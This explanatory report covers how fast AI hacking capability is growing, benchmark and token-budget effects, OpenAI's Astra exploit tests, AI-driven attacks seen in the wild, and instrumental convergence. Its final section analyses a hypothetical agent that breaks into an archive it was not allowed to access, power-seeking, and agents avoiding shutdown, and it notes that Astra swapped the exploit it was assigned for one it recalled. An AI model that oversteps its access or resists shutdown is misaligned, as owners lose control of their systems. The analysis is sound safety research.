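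Suppose an agent solves 80% of the tasks that take an expert one hour and 50% of those that take four hours. Its 80% horizon is one hour, and its 50% horizon is four hours. The horizon measures how long the work would take the expert, so the agent itself may need only a few minutes.

AISI's tasks cover separate skills such as reverse engineering and breaking into websites. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, used a similar method and a study of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives its results. The last column below shows what each doubling time would mean over a year:

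| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth of the horizon in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

The two recent estimates of doubling time differ less than they appear to. AISI's estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which model it left out, and Lyptus used different tasks, many from public hacking competitions. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software engineering, a broader skill. These figures are too imprecise to show that one field is advancing faster than the other, but they all imply at least a fourfold increase each year.

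The horizons themselves are harder to compare across studies. Lyptus found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded at half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Lyptus's founder had put the best models' 50% horizon at only six minutes. Together, the two results would imply a doubling time of less than two months. But the June 2025 study itself estimated a doubling time of about five months, and it gave models only one attempt and had what Peters calls clear limitations. Much of the apparent jump therefore probably comes from the change in method.

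Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI doesn't know whether these results are an exception or the start of faster growth, partly because its tasks have become too easy. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. When a model never fails at the longest tasks, the test can't distinguish a horizon of 15 hours from one of 50. AISI has also timed people on only a little over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

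### The effect of the token budget

An agent uses tokens for every command it writes, every result it reads and all its reasoning. Researchers usually stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, and that limit can change the result more than the choice of model does. AISI calculated its doubling times with a limit of 2.5 million tokens a task. When it raised the limit to 50 million, the 80% horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The longest task in its collection in May took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation.

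Lyptus found a similar effect. According to a summary of its study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave the model 10 million tokens for the tasks it had failed.

Long tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts them off first. According to AISI's figures, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. An agent that fails a ten-hour task at 2.5 million tokens may lack the skill, or it may have been making good progress when the test ended.

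The token limit also affects how fast agents seem to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a horizon that doubled every 4.7 months grew 60% faster, it would double in just under three months. Tests with a low limit are useful for comparing models over time under equal conditions, but they underestimate what attackers can do now and how quickly that is growing.

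Attackers can afford the higher token limit. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average attempt at 50 million tokens cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens. A full run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6.

More tokens bring diminishing returns, though. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Some attempts will fail however many tokens the agent has, because it has made a fatal error or is following an idea that can't work. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

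### OpenAI's Critical level

Developers use such tests to decide what precautions a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of hacking ability for this purpose. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model reaches the lower level, High, if it can either develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems over a network or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

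A model reaches the higher level, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, important real systems without human intervention. A hardened system is one whose owner has closed off unnecessary ways in and switched on strong protections. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal. Critical differs from High mainly in the range of targets and the absence of human help.

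In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach it. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, so the classification was costly for the company. OpenAI's description of what Astra can do matches the first condition more closely than the second.

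The benchmark results behind the decision include Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test with 41 published flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. But OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

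The strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes laboratory attacks on real products. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to compromise a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Experts watched for safety and checked the results but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

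The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also found several zero-days in the operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account, all in less than 12 hours. A person had to notice the problem with the browser and set the new task, but Astra did the research itself.

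These tests show that Astra can develop zero-day exploits for hardened software without expert guidance. But the framework requires this ability across many systems, and OpenAI has described only one browser and one operating system in any detail. OpenAI withheld their names to protect users, which is reasonable but prevents outsiders from judging how hard the targets were.

Irregular's results are more mixed. It set Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's findings, because Irregular used other targets, gave the models no access to the public internet and may define "fully hardened" more strictly. Astra also solved 39% of the challenges Irregular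 had rated hard, but only 30% of those rated medium. Predictions of what a model will find difficult are evidently still unreliable, which also makes it difficult to say which targets count as "hardened".

### What the tests leave out

AISI's ranges have no human defenders and lack the usual defensive software, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. At Harrow, an agent that triggers an alert on its third step may lose access to the web server before it reaches the fourth.

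An agent without this penalty has little reason to be careful, and an agent that is better at hacking isn't necessarily better at avoiding detection. In Irregular's shorter tests, Astra's success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 85%, but their success rates at avoiding detection were almost the same, at 52% and 51%.

A cyber range also always has a solution. Experts built a complete route through The Last Ones, so an agent that keeps looking should eventually find the next step. A real network may have no such route, and the agent that spent two weeks attacking Perplexity did not find one. A real network may also contain decades-old programs, undocumented repairs and hundreds of machines that give an attacker no further access. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government account of trying out these models in its own cyber defence, warns that tests in artificial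 environments give a limited picture of real use.

Players have published solutions to some practice networks, and an agent with internet access can look them up. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports agents doing this. Such a run measures an agent's ability to find instructions more than its ability to attack an unfamiliar network.

These omissions make agents look more capable against real companies than they are, while low token limits and simple harnesses make them look less capable. Nobody has measured both effects together, so a 20-hour simulated attack can't be treated as equivalent to a 20-hour attack on a real company.

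### Tests with active defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested an attacking agent on several practice networks, first unopposed and then against AI defenders that fixed weaknesses, watched for intruders and responded to them during the attack. They tried three arrangements: one defender at a point the attacker had to pass, a separate defender on every machine, and a single defender with administrator access to the whole network.

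Alone, the attacker did well on most of the networks. It captured every flag on one network of 6 machines and another of 30, and it took over all 16 machines on a simulated military intelligence network from the company CYBER RANGES. Against the most effective defence, it captured no flags on the first two networks and took over no machines on the military one.

On a company network, also from CYBER RANGES, the defender only limited the damage. The attacker progressed three times more slowly and compromised 45% fewer machines, about 6 instead of 11. The defender in these tests used Opus 4.6. A smaller model, designed to run on a company's own computers, detected the attacker ten times faster on the same network. But it didn't replace the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out. The attacker compromised 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

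The conditions favoured the defenders in some ways. On the networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker had only 60 minutes, so a score of zero means the defence held for an hour. A defender with administrator rights could also change settings on every machine within minutes, without having to consider whether employees could still work. At Harrow, a change that keeps out an attacker might also stop the invoice system. Most small firms have no such defender.

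The results may also depend on who ran the tests. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the smaller model, and for CYBER RANGES, and both companies benefit if ranges with AI defenders become popular. The researchers did publish the smaller model's failure, which makes the favourable results more credible. The tests predate Astra, and nobody knows whether the same defences would work against it. AISI is building ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which should provide more independent evidence.

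## What do real attacks show about the size of the effect?

Suppose Harrow Freight discovers that someone has copied its payroll data, and the company wants to know whether the thief used AI. Harrow can tell from its records which requests reached the web server, but not whether a person, an ordinary script or an agent wrote them. The company that ran the attacker's model could read the prompts, but it can't see inside Harrow's network. If the model ran on the attacker's own computer, only the attacker has the prompts.

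Each AI provider also sees only its own customers. In the campaign against online shops, the agents ran on a component labelled "claudecode_deepseek-v4.1-flash". *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) reports that Fagerland takes this to mean Anthropic's coding agent running a cheap DeepSeek model. If he is right, the prompts went to whoever ran the DeepSeek model, and Anthropic's records would show little of the campaign, one of the largest known that year.

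Investigators who can't see an attacker's prompts have to infer the use of AI from traces. In an attack on an Amazon cloud account, an intruder ran a script with stolen credentials within eight minutes of obtaining them. Sysdig concluded that a model had probably written the script because it had many comments, handled errors thoroughly and appeared so quickly. The inference is reasonable, but careful programmers also write comments, and an attacker can prepare a script in advance.

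Such errors can badly distort a count even when the total is nearly right. Suppose attackers use AI in 100 of 1,000 attacks. An analyst who recognises 60 of those and wrongly suspects AI in 5% of the other 900 will report 105 AI attacks, 45 of which involved no AI.

Even when an attack is correctly labeled AI-driven, the label gives little information about how much AI contributed. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, described an attacker who stole configuration files from FortiGate devices, which protect the edge of a company's network. The attacker used AI to help write scripts that decrypted and sorted the files, but appeared to choose victims through automated mass scanning, which attackers have used for decades.

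Much of the most detailed evidence comes from careless attackers. CrowdStrike learned how four of them operated between May and August 2026 because they had left their agent frameworks in folders open to the internet, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026). Fagerland found the attackers who used Cairn through similar exposure, and assumed that state groups would know how to secure their control pages. These cases probably make attackers look less skilled than they typically are.

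Many of the companies that publish figures also sell protection, which gives them a reason to publish the most alarming ones. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which announced a shift to autonomous attacks, also promotes Google's own AI defence product. CrowdStrike's advice after the Vapor Panda campaign included installing a detection tool "such as the CrowdStrike Falcon sensor", National Law Review reports. These companies' figures may still be accurate, and few others have access to so many attacks, but the conflict of interest makes confirmation from victims or journalists especially valuable. Reuters provided some for the shop campaign by examining the hacker's activity itself and contacting the companies involved.

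### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic carried out the largest detailed study of attackers' own requests. They selected 832 accounts with enough detail to classify from those the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques from the summaries and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

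| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection in some form | 84% |
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Between the first and second six months, attackers' requests shifted towards work inside networks they had already entered. Searches for valid accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues call this shift subtle. The median account used 16 techniques in both periods.

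The risk scores changed much more. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. A moderate change in behaviour could produce such a jump if many accounts had scores near the cut-off. For example, if the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average would need to rise by about six points.

The score also doesn't measure uplift. It combines up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and methods, up to 35 for what the model and its interface could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm. An attacker who made the same requests to a more capable model could therefore score higher, and Anthropic released several better models during the year.

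Guru and colleagues checked whether attackers' technical skill explained the results. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. The correlation could be weak because AI lets unskilled people do dangerous things. But Claude graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in those grades would also weaken the correlation.

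The study also leaves out attackers whom Anthropic didn't catch, those who used other companies' models and those whose activity was too unclear to classify. If Anthropic became better at catching attackers who work inside victims' networks, the share of high-risk accounts would rise even if attackers' behavior didn't change. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also say that more attackers are using AI, but a change in the mix of accounts in their sample can't show that.

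The study is therefore good evidence of what attackers ask a model to do, but weak evidence of how common AI is in cybercrime. It also can't show what the same people would have achieved without AI.

Verizon, an American telecommunications company, included some of these results in its annual Data Breach Investigations Report for 2026. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic gave Verizon an analysis of 11 months of data and later extended it to the full year. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) presents the two publications as a collaboration. Verizon's figures from Anthropic come largely from the same accounts as the study's, so they don't confirm it independently.

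### Exploited vulnerabilities

Counts of all attacks avoid the bias of looking at one provider's customers. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit vulnerabilities. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, gives the main figures, and TechRadar gives Google's later count of zero-days:

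| What Google counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Newly disclosed vulnerabilities | 5,045 in January 2026 | 10,740 in August 2026 |
| Vulnerabilities that attackers exploited | 127 in all of 2025 | 141 from January to August 2026 |
| Exploited zero-days | at least 8 a month in 2025 | 11 a month in 2026 |

Attackers exploited about 10.6 vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and 17.6 a month in the first eight months of 2026, an increase of two thirds. Exploited zero-days rose by a little over a third. If the two counts are comparable, subtracting zero-days from the total suggests that exploited n-days rose from fewer than three a month to nearly seven. This fits Google's explanation that attackers are rapidly turning dangerous published flaws into exploits, without "a flood of new zero-days".

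In August, attackers exploited 22 zero-days. If zero-days appeared independently at an average of 11 a month, about one month in 400 would have 22 or more. But zero-days often come in clusters, because one attacker may use several together, so a single high month is weak evidence of a lasting change.

None of this establishes that AI caused the increase. Google's researchers say only that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier or more efficient to use AI on patches and published flaws than to look for new zero-days. Other explanations fit the figures. When twice as many vulnerabilities become public, attackers have more to choose from, and investigators who search harder will notice more attacks. AI may also have increased exploitation indirectly, because defenders used it to find some of the flaws later published.

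A campaign against PaperCut, software for managing printers, is an example of what Google describes. According to TechRadar, it began four days after two flaws in the software became public, and the attacker probably used AI to build and test the exploits and to compile a list of targets. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, found that the attacker had entered more than 223 PaperCut systems by the end of 1 September. AI very likely helped, but attackers have sometimes exploited new flaws within days without it, so even this case doesn't show how many victims AI added.

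### Attacks by agents

The Vanguard USA reports that CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks that AI agents appeared to carry out in September 2026, and 126 in October by the time it published its Vapor Panda report near the end of the month. These counts don't show that AI caused more attacks overall, because some of the attackers may previously have broken into the same number of companies by hand.

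CrowdStrike also knew better what to look for by October. Analysts who recognise the traces that a framework such as ARTEX leaves can identify attacks they would earlier have recorded as ordinary intrusions. It is unclear what CrowdStrike counts as one attack. It estimated that Vapor Panda alone had compromised about 140 organisations in October, more than the 126 attacks in its monthly count, so it can't have counted each compromised organisation as an attack. The near tripling in one month probably reflects some real growth, given how quickly ARTEX spread, but two months of data are not enough to calculate a reliable growth rate.

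CrowdStrike's annual report for 2025 found that activity by attackers who use AI rose by 89% in a year, according to ITmedia's *「侵入4分後にデータが消える」 AI悪用で“攻撃が速過ぎる”今、セキュリティチームが勝つには* (2026). This figure has a similar problem, because it can rise when existing attackers start using AI, even if the number of attacks doesn't change. Suppose 1,000 criminals each carry out one attack a month, and the number who use AI rises from 100 to 189. Activity by attackers who use AI would rise by 89%, but the total would stay at 1,000 attacks a month.

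The same report found that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to begin lateral movement after breaking in, compared with about 48 minutes a year earlier. This leaves defenders less time to respond, whatever the cause. But the average covers cybercrime in general, so it doesn't show how much of the change is due to AI. Stolen passwords also speed up intrusions, because an attacker who can log in normally faces fewer obstacles.

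### The cost of a break-in

Fagerland's estimate for the campaign against online shops is unusual because it includes failed attempts. The agents used about $5,000 worth of tokens on 1,200 sites, or about $4.17 a site. If 100 of those attempts (8.3%) succeeded, each successful break-in cost about $50 on average. The agents broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, so the actual average was slightly lower.

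Fagerland's data on individual tasks give a similar result. The average task cost about $5, including those that failed or ended early, and about 10% of attacks succeeded across the groups he studied. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* reports that this hacker's cluster accounted for 1,139 of the 1,269 attack projects Fagerland tracked, so the two calculations use mostly the same attacks. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* points out that the total cost is also an estimate from token use, which nobody has checked against a bill.

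The $50 per break-in covers only the tokens. If the hacker also spent 60 hours on the campaign, worth $30 an hour, and paid $700 for servers, the total would be $7,500, or $75 per break-in. Even three times as much per break-in would be cheap compared with hiring someone to spend a day trying to break into one site.

But a break-in isn't necessarily worth anything. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the attack reached only a separate site with product support information. If one break-in in 20 gave the hacker something to sell, each useful break-in would have cost about $1,000 in tokens.

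Ordinary scanners can also check 1,200 sites very cheaply, but they mostly look for known problems. The Business Times reports that the agents failed to find a weakness in one large company's main application, then searched digital records for related systems. They found a control panel and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they had exploited a subtle flaw in it. If the report is accurate, the agents did work that would previously have required a patient person, which is better evidence of uplift than the number of sites.

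The cost also depends heavily on the attack and the model. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents alone took in about 1.4 billion tokens, according to The Vanguard USA. At the underground prices Google found, from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, those tokens would cost between $140 and $35,000. An expensive model may be worth using only against a target such as a bank or a foreign ministry.

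### Stolen model access

An attacker can avoid paying for tokens by using someone else's account, which is called LLMjacking. The attacker steals a key to an AI service or the credentials of a company's cloud account, then runs models at the owner's expense. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) reports that the intruder in the eight-minute attack Sysdig investigated moved through 19 identities in the victim's cloud and also used the stolen access to run AI models. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, also found that attackers who break into cloud systems increasingly target the AI services there.

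TechRadar reports that fraudulent use cost victims more than $100,000 a day in several cases handled in 2026 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response team. At $50 each, $100,000 would pay for 2,000 break-ins like those in the shop campaign. However, some thieves resell the access rather than use it for attacks, and $100,000 buys fewer tokens from an expensive model than from the cheap one used in that campaign.

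Attackers can also use stolen access to pay for further thefts. According to The Vanguard USA, Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents stealing keys, and Amazon called this "a self-sustaining operation" because the stolen keys were used to pay for the search for more.

Such an operation can grow only if each key pays for more searching than it takes to find the next one. Suppose each search uses $5 worth of tokens and one search in 20 finds a working key, so each new key takes $100 of searching. If the thieves can use $300 worth of tokens with a key before its owner cancels it, they can find three more. If the owner has set a spending limit of $50, the key pays for only half the searching needed to find another, and the operation runs out of keys unless the thieves add their own money.

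Stolen access reduces the attacker's token costs to almost nothing while it lasts. The attacker still has to pay for servers, the operator's time and the work of turning a break-in into money.

### The criminologists' objection

Criminologists who study underground markets have good reasons to doubt that a new technology will transform cybercrime. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) found that much of the work behind illegal online services is tedious, such as maintaining servers and dealing with customers. The study predates today's AI models, but its argument applies to them. Many criminals rent tools that a few others have made, so they gain little from a model that helps to write an attack, and they still have to find a way to collect the money.

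Research on criminal forums has some advantages over companies' reports. Researchers can read what criminals tell each other, including complaints about tools that don't work, and academics usually have no security product to sell. But forums mainly show what people are willing to discuss. State groups and the most capable criminals have little reason to describe their methods there, and a study of old posts can miss tools that have spread since.

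Evidence from 2025 mostly supported the sceptics. Google Threat Intelligence Group described the gains it saw in the last quarter of that year as productivity improvements in tasks such as reconnaissance and malware development. By autumn 2026, however, ordinary criminals were using agents to carry out intrusions. Fagerland identified more than 20 Cairn control pages as probably malicious, and all of their users seemed to want money. Cisco's security research team, Talos, found malicious users writing sophisticated code with AI and using it to expand criminal operations, though their skill varied widely.

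CrowdStrike's case with the least skilled attacker is even harder for sceptics to explain. An attacker in Indonesia gave Claude Code more than 800 "skills", ready-made sets of instructions taken mostly from public code collections. The attacker had limited technical training and sometimes had to push the model to continue, but still compromised several Indonesian government domains and some private companies, according to kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*. CrowdStrike concludes, with moderate confidence, that agents may be turning basic intrusions into a commodity. It also warns that low-skilled hackers will probably become much more dangerous within 12 months, according to Geller (2026) in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, but nobody can check that forecast yet.

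These cases contradict the view that criminals use AI only for minor support tasks, but the economic part of the sceptics' argument has held up better. The Indonesian attacker relied on components that other people had made, much as earlier criminals rented their tools, and underground sellers now offer access to AI models as one more service. There is little evidence that agents have made criminals richer. The hacker who attacked the shops seems to have wanted lasting access to payment systems for later use, and nobody has reported any income from it. Another of the hackers Fagerland watched stole a large collection of credit card data, but someone still had to sell or use the cards before the banks cancelled them.

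## Why would an agent attack a system that nobody told it to attack?

Unlike the attacks described so far, an unsanctioned attack is one that the person in charge of the agent didn't want. Suppose Harrow Freight asks an agent to match last month's invoices to its bank payments, but some of the invoices are in an archive on a server that the agent has no password for. Nobody mentions hacking, but the agent could finish the job by breaking into the archive. An agent that did so would be misaligned because, although it was pursuing the goal Harrow gave it, neither Harrow nor its developer intended it to use those means.

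### Instrumental convergence

Researchers predicted this kind of behaviour long before AI systems could hack. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm, because almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteracted them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims help with many final goals in many situations. Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

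An aim of this kind is an instrumental sub-goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. Likewise, Harrow's agent can have a reason to look for a password simply because the password would help it reach another goal.

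Hacking can provide several things that are useful for many different goals:

| What helps with many goals | How hacking could provide it |
|---|---|
| Credentials | Files and mailboxes on one machine often hold keys to others |
| Computing power | A stolen cloud account pays for more tokens or more copies of the agent |
| Continued operation | A second machine gives the agent somewhere to run if its owner stops the first |
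| Freedom from interference | Administrator rights let the agent change the rules that limit it |

A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove these reasons. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use more resources to check and recheck the count. But it would keep checking only if doing so had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do. He also warns that the thesis doesn't make an agent's particular actions easy to predict. Harrow could use it to predict that access to more machines would be useful to its agent, but not that the agent would break into the archive.

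### Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. The idea behind their theorem fits in a small decision tree:

```
start --- left ---- A
      |
      +-- right --- B, C or D
```

An agent can go left and get outcome A, or go right and choose between B, C and D. A might be shutdown, and the others might be things the agent could do if it kept running. If someone assigns each outcome a random value, in the same way for all four, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best outcome is on the right three times in four.

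The theorem doesn't require random values. Any four different values, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be distributed among the outcomes in 24 ways. The largest falls on A in six of these and on the right-hand branch in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for reward functions, which are rules that give every state of the world a number. If the wider branch contains a copy of the narrower one, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the wider branch as favour the narrower one. This is what they mean when they say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

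They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure the power of a state s as:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in the state, and V\*(s) is the total reward an agent can collect from there if it acts as well as possible. γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each value in the tree is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent stays at the outcome it chooses, the left branch has a power of 0.5 and the right branch 0.75.

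An agent usually can't leave the shutdown state, so shutdown gives it very few options. Turner and colleagues show that agents which maximise their average reward over the long run therefore tend to avoid shutdown. In their Pac-Man example, a ghost will catch the player on the left, so going right is best under most reward functions, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real scoring.

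The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent can see which state it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, which means it always takes the actions that earn the most reward.
- The wider branch contains a copy of the narrower one.
- For the result about shutdown, only the long-run average reward matters.

Harrow's agent can't see the whole network, and trained models make mistakes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover neither case, though they expect their main conclusions to hold more widely. They also suggest that agents would gather resources at others' expense, but this is a conjecture.

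In this tree, the agent can also take either branch without penalty. Breaking into the archive might give Harrow's agent more options, but Harrow might also notice and switch the agent off, leaving it with fewer. The theorem can't establish which branch leaves more options in a real network.

### Objections to counting outcomes

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers a perfectly rational agent whose desires are drawn at random. He finds that in a one-off choice between any two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Random desires therefore give no general reason to expect an agent to seize resources rather than leave them alone.

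Gallow does find a bias towards keeping options open when an agent makes a series of choices, much as Turner and colleagues did. He imagines an agent that can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes and random desires, it would take the first only if it liked that one best, so it would wait nine times out of ten.

But this bias can work against survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and it gets the same choice again each time it survives. Roulette can lead to many more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false.

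Gallow considers preserving one's own desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. An agent that wanted to keep its goals would have a reason to interfere with the systems its developer uses to retrain it. In Gallow's simple case, an agent that keeps its desires can choose between two outcomes, while one that changes them will end up with a fixed one. By the same reasoning as in the tree, an agent with random desires would favour keeping them two times in three. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this item, rejecting the idea that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

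Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that counting outcomes is a good way to predict behaviour. He imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. If counting outcomes predicted behaviour, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, and the danger would be easy to remove. But if agents valued all the sheep-counting states about equally, we could predict little from the number of states. Similarly, if the agent in the small tree values B, C and D identically, they amount to one outcome, and the right-hand branch is best only half the time.

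Thorstad also objects that an agent's values are not drawn at random. Many rearrangements of his own values would favour robbing an old lady, but it isn't luck that he would rather help her across the street. Training can likewise make some values much more likely than others. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good reward functions, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Training can also make break-ins more likely than random values would, as when a developer rewards an agent for capturing flags in hacking exercises.

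In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the thesis that agents will tend to seek power whatever their final goals. But he thinks the thesis may predict little, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without knowing those goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An agent that matches invoices has no such chance, so its task and training are better guides to what it will do.

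### The choice within a single task

Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and probably fail. Whether an agent should pursue something depends on the cost, the chance of success and the alternatives. For an agent that weighs only reward, these considerations give a simple condition for breaking in:

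(chance that the break-in works × reward) − perceived cost > chance that honest work succeeds × reward

The perceived downside of a break-in includes the effort it takes and the penalty the agent expects if caught, multiplied by how likely the agent thinks it is to be caught. Suppose that matching all the invoices earns Harrow's agent 100 points, that a break-in would work half the time, and that the perceived downside is 20 points. Breaking in is then worth 30 points to the agent, which is half of 100 minus the 20-point downside.

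Now suppose the agent has time for six honest attempts. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the task is impossible without the archive, and that otherwise each attempt will succeed half the time. At the start, its chance of succeeding honestly is about 89%, so honest work is worth about 89 points and the agent has no reason to break in. After five failures, it should think the task is probably impossible without the archive. Its last honest attempt has only about an 11% chance of success and is worth about 11 points, so the agent breaks in, even though its values haven't changed.

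If the agent knows from the start that the task is impossible by honest means, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero. It then breaks in whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost, even slightly. Impossible tasks are therefore especially dangerous, and a developer may not know which of its tasks are impossible.

The condition is equivalent to reward × (chance of success by breaking in − chance of success by honest work) > perceived downside. A larger reward therefore encourages a break-in only if breaking in is more likely to work than honest work. An agent that gets better at hacking, but not at matching invoices, may start breaking in even though its values stay the same.

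Harrow could change the result by adding a penalty. If the agent expects to lose 400 points when caught and thinks there is a 20% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is 80 points, which is more than a break-in could earn. At a 2% chance, the expected penalty is only 8 points. An agent that mistakes a real server for part of a test may expect no penalty at all.

Harrow could also reward an honest report that the task can't be done. In this example, the report would have to earn more than 30 points to be worth more than a break-in. But a generous reward for admitting failure might lead the agent to give up on tasks it could have finished.

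### Agents with other values

Few people consider only the reward when deciding what to do. Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because although he has plenty of uses for the money, he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. If training gave Harrow's agent a similar reluctance to enter systems without permission, the agent would see more downside to a break-in. In the example above, another 30 points of perceived downside would be enough to stop it from breaking in, even on an impossible task.

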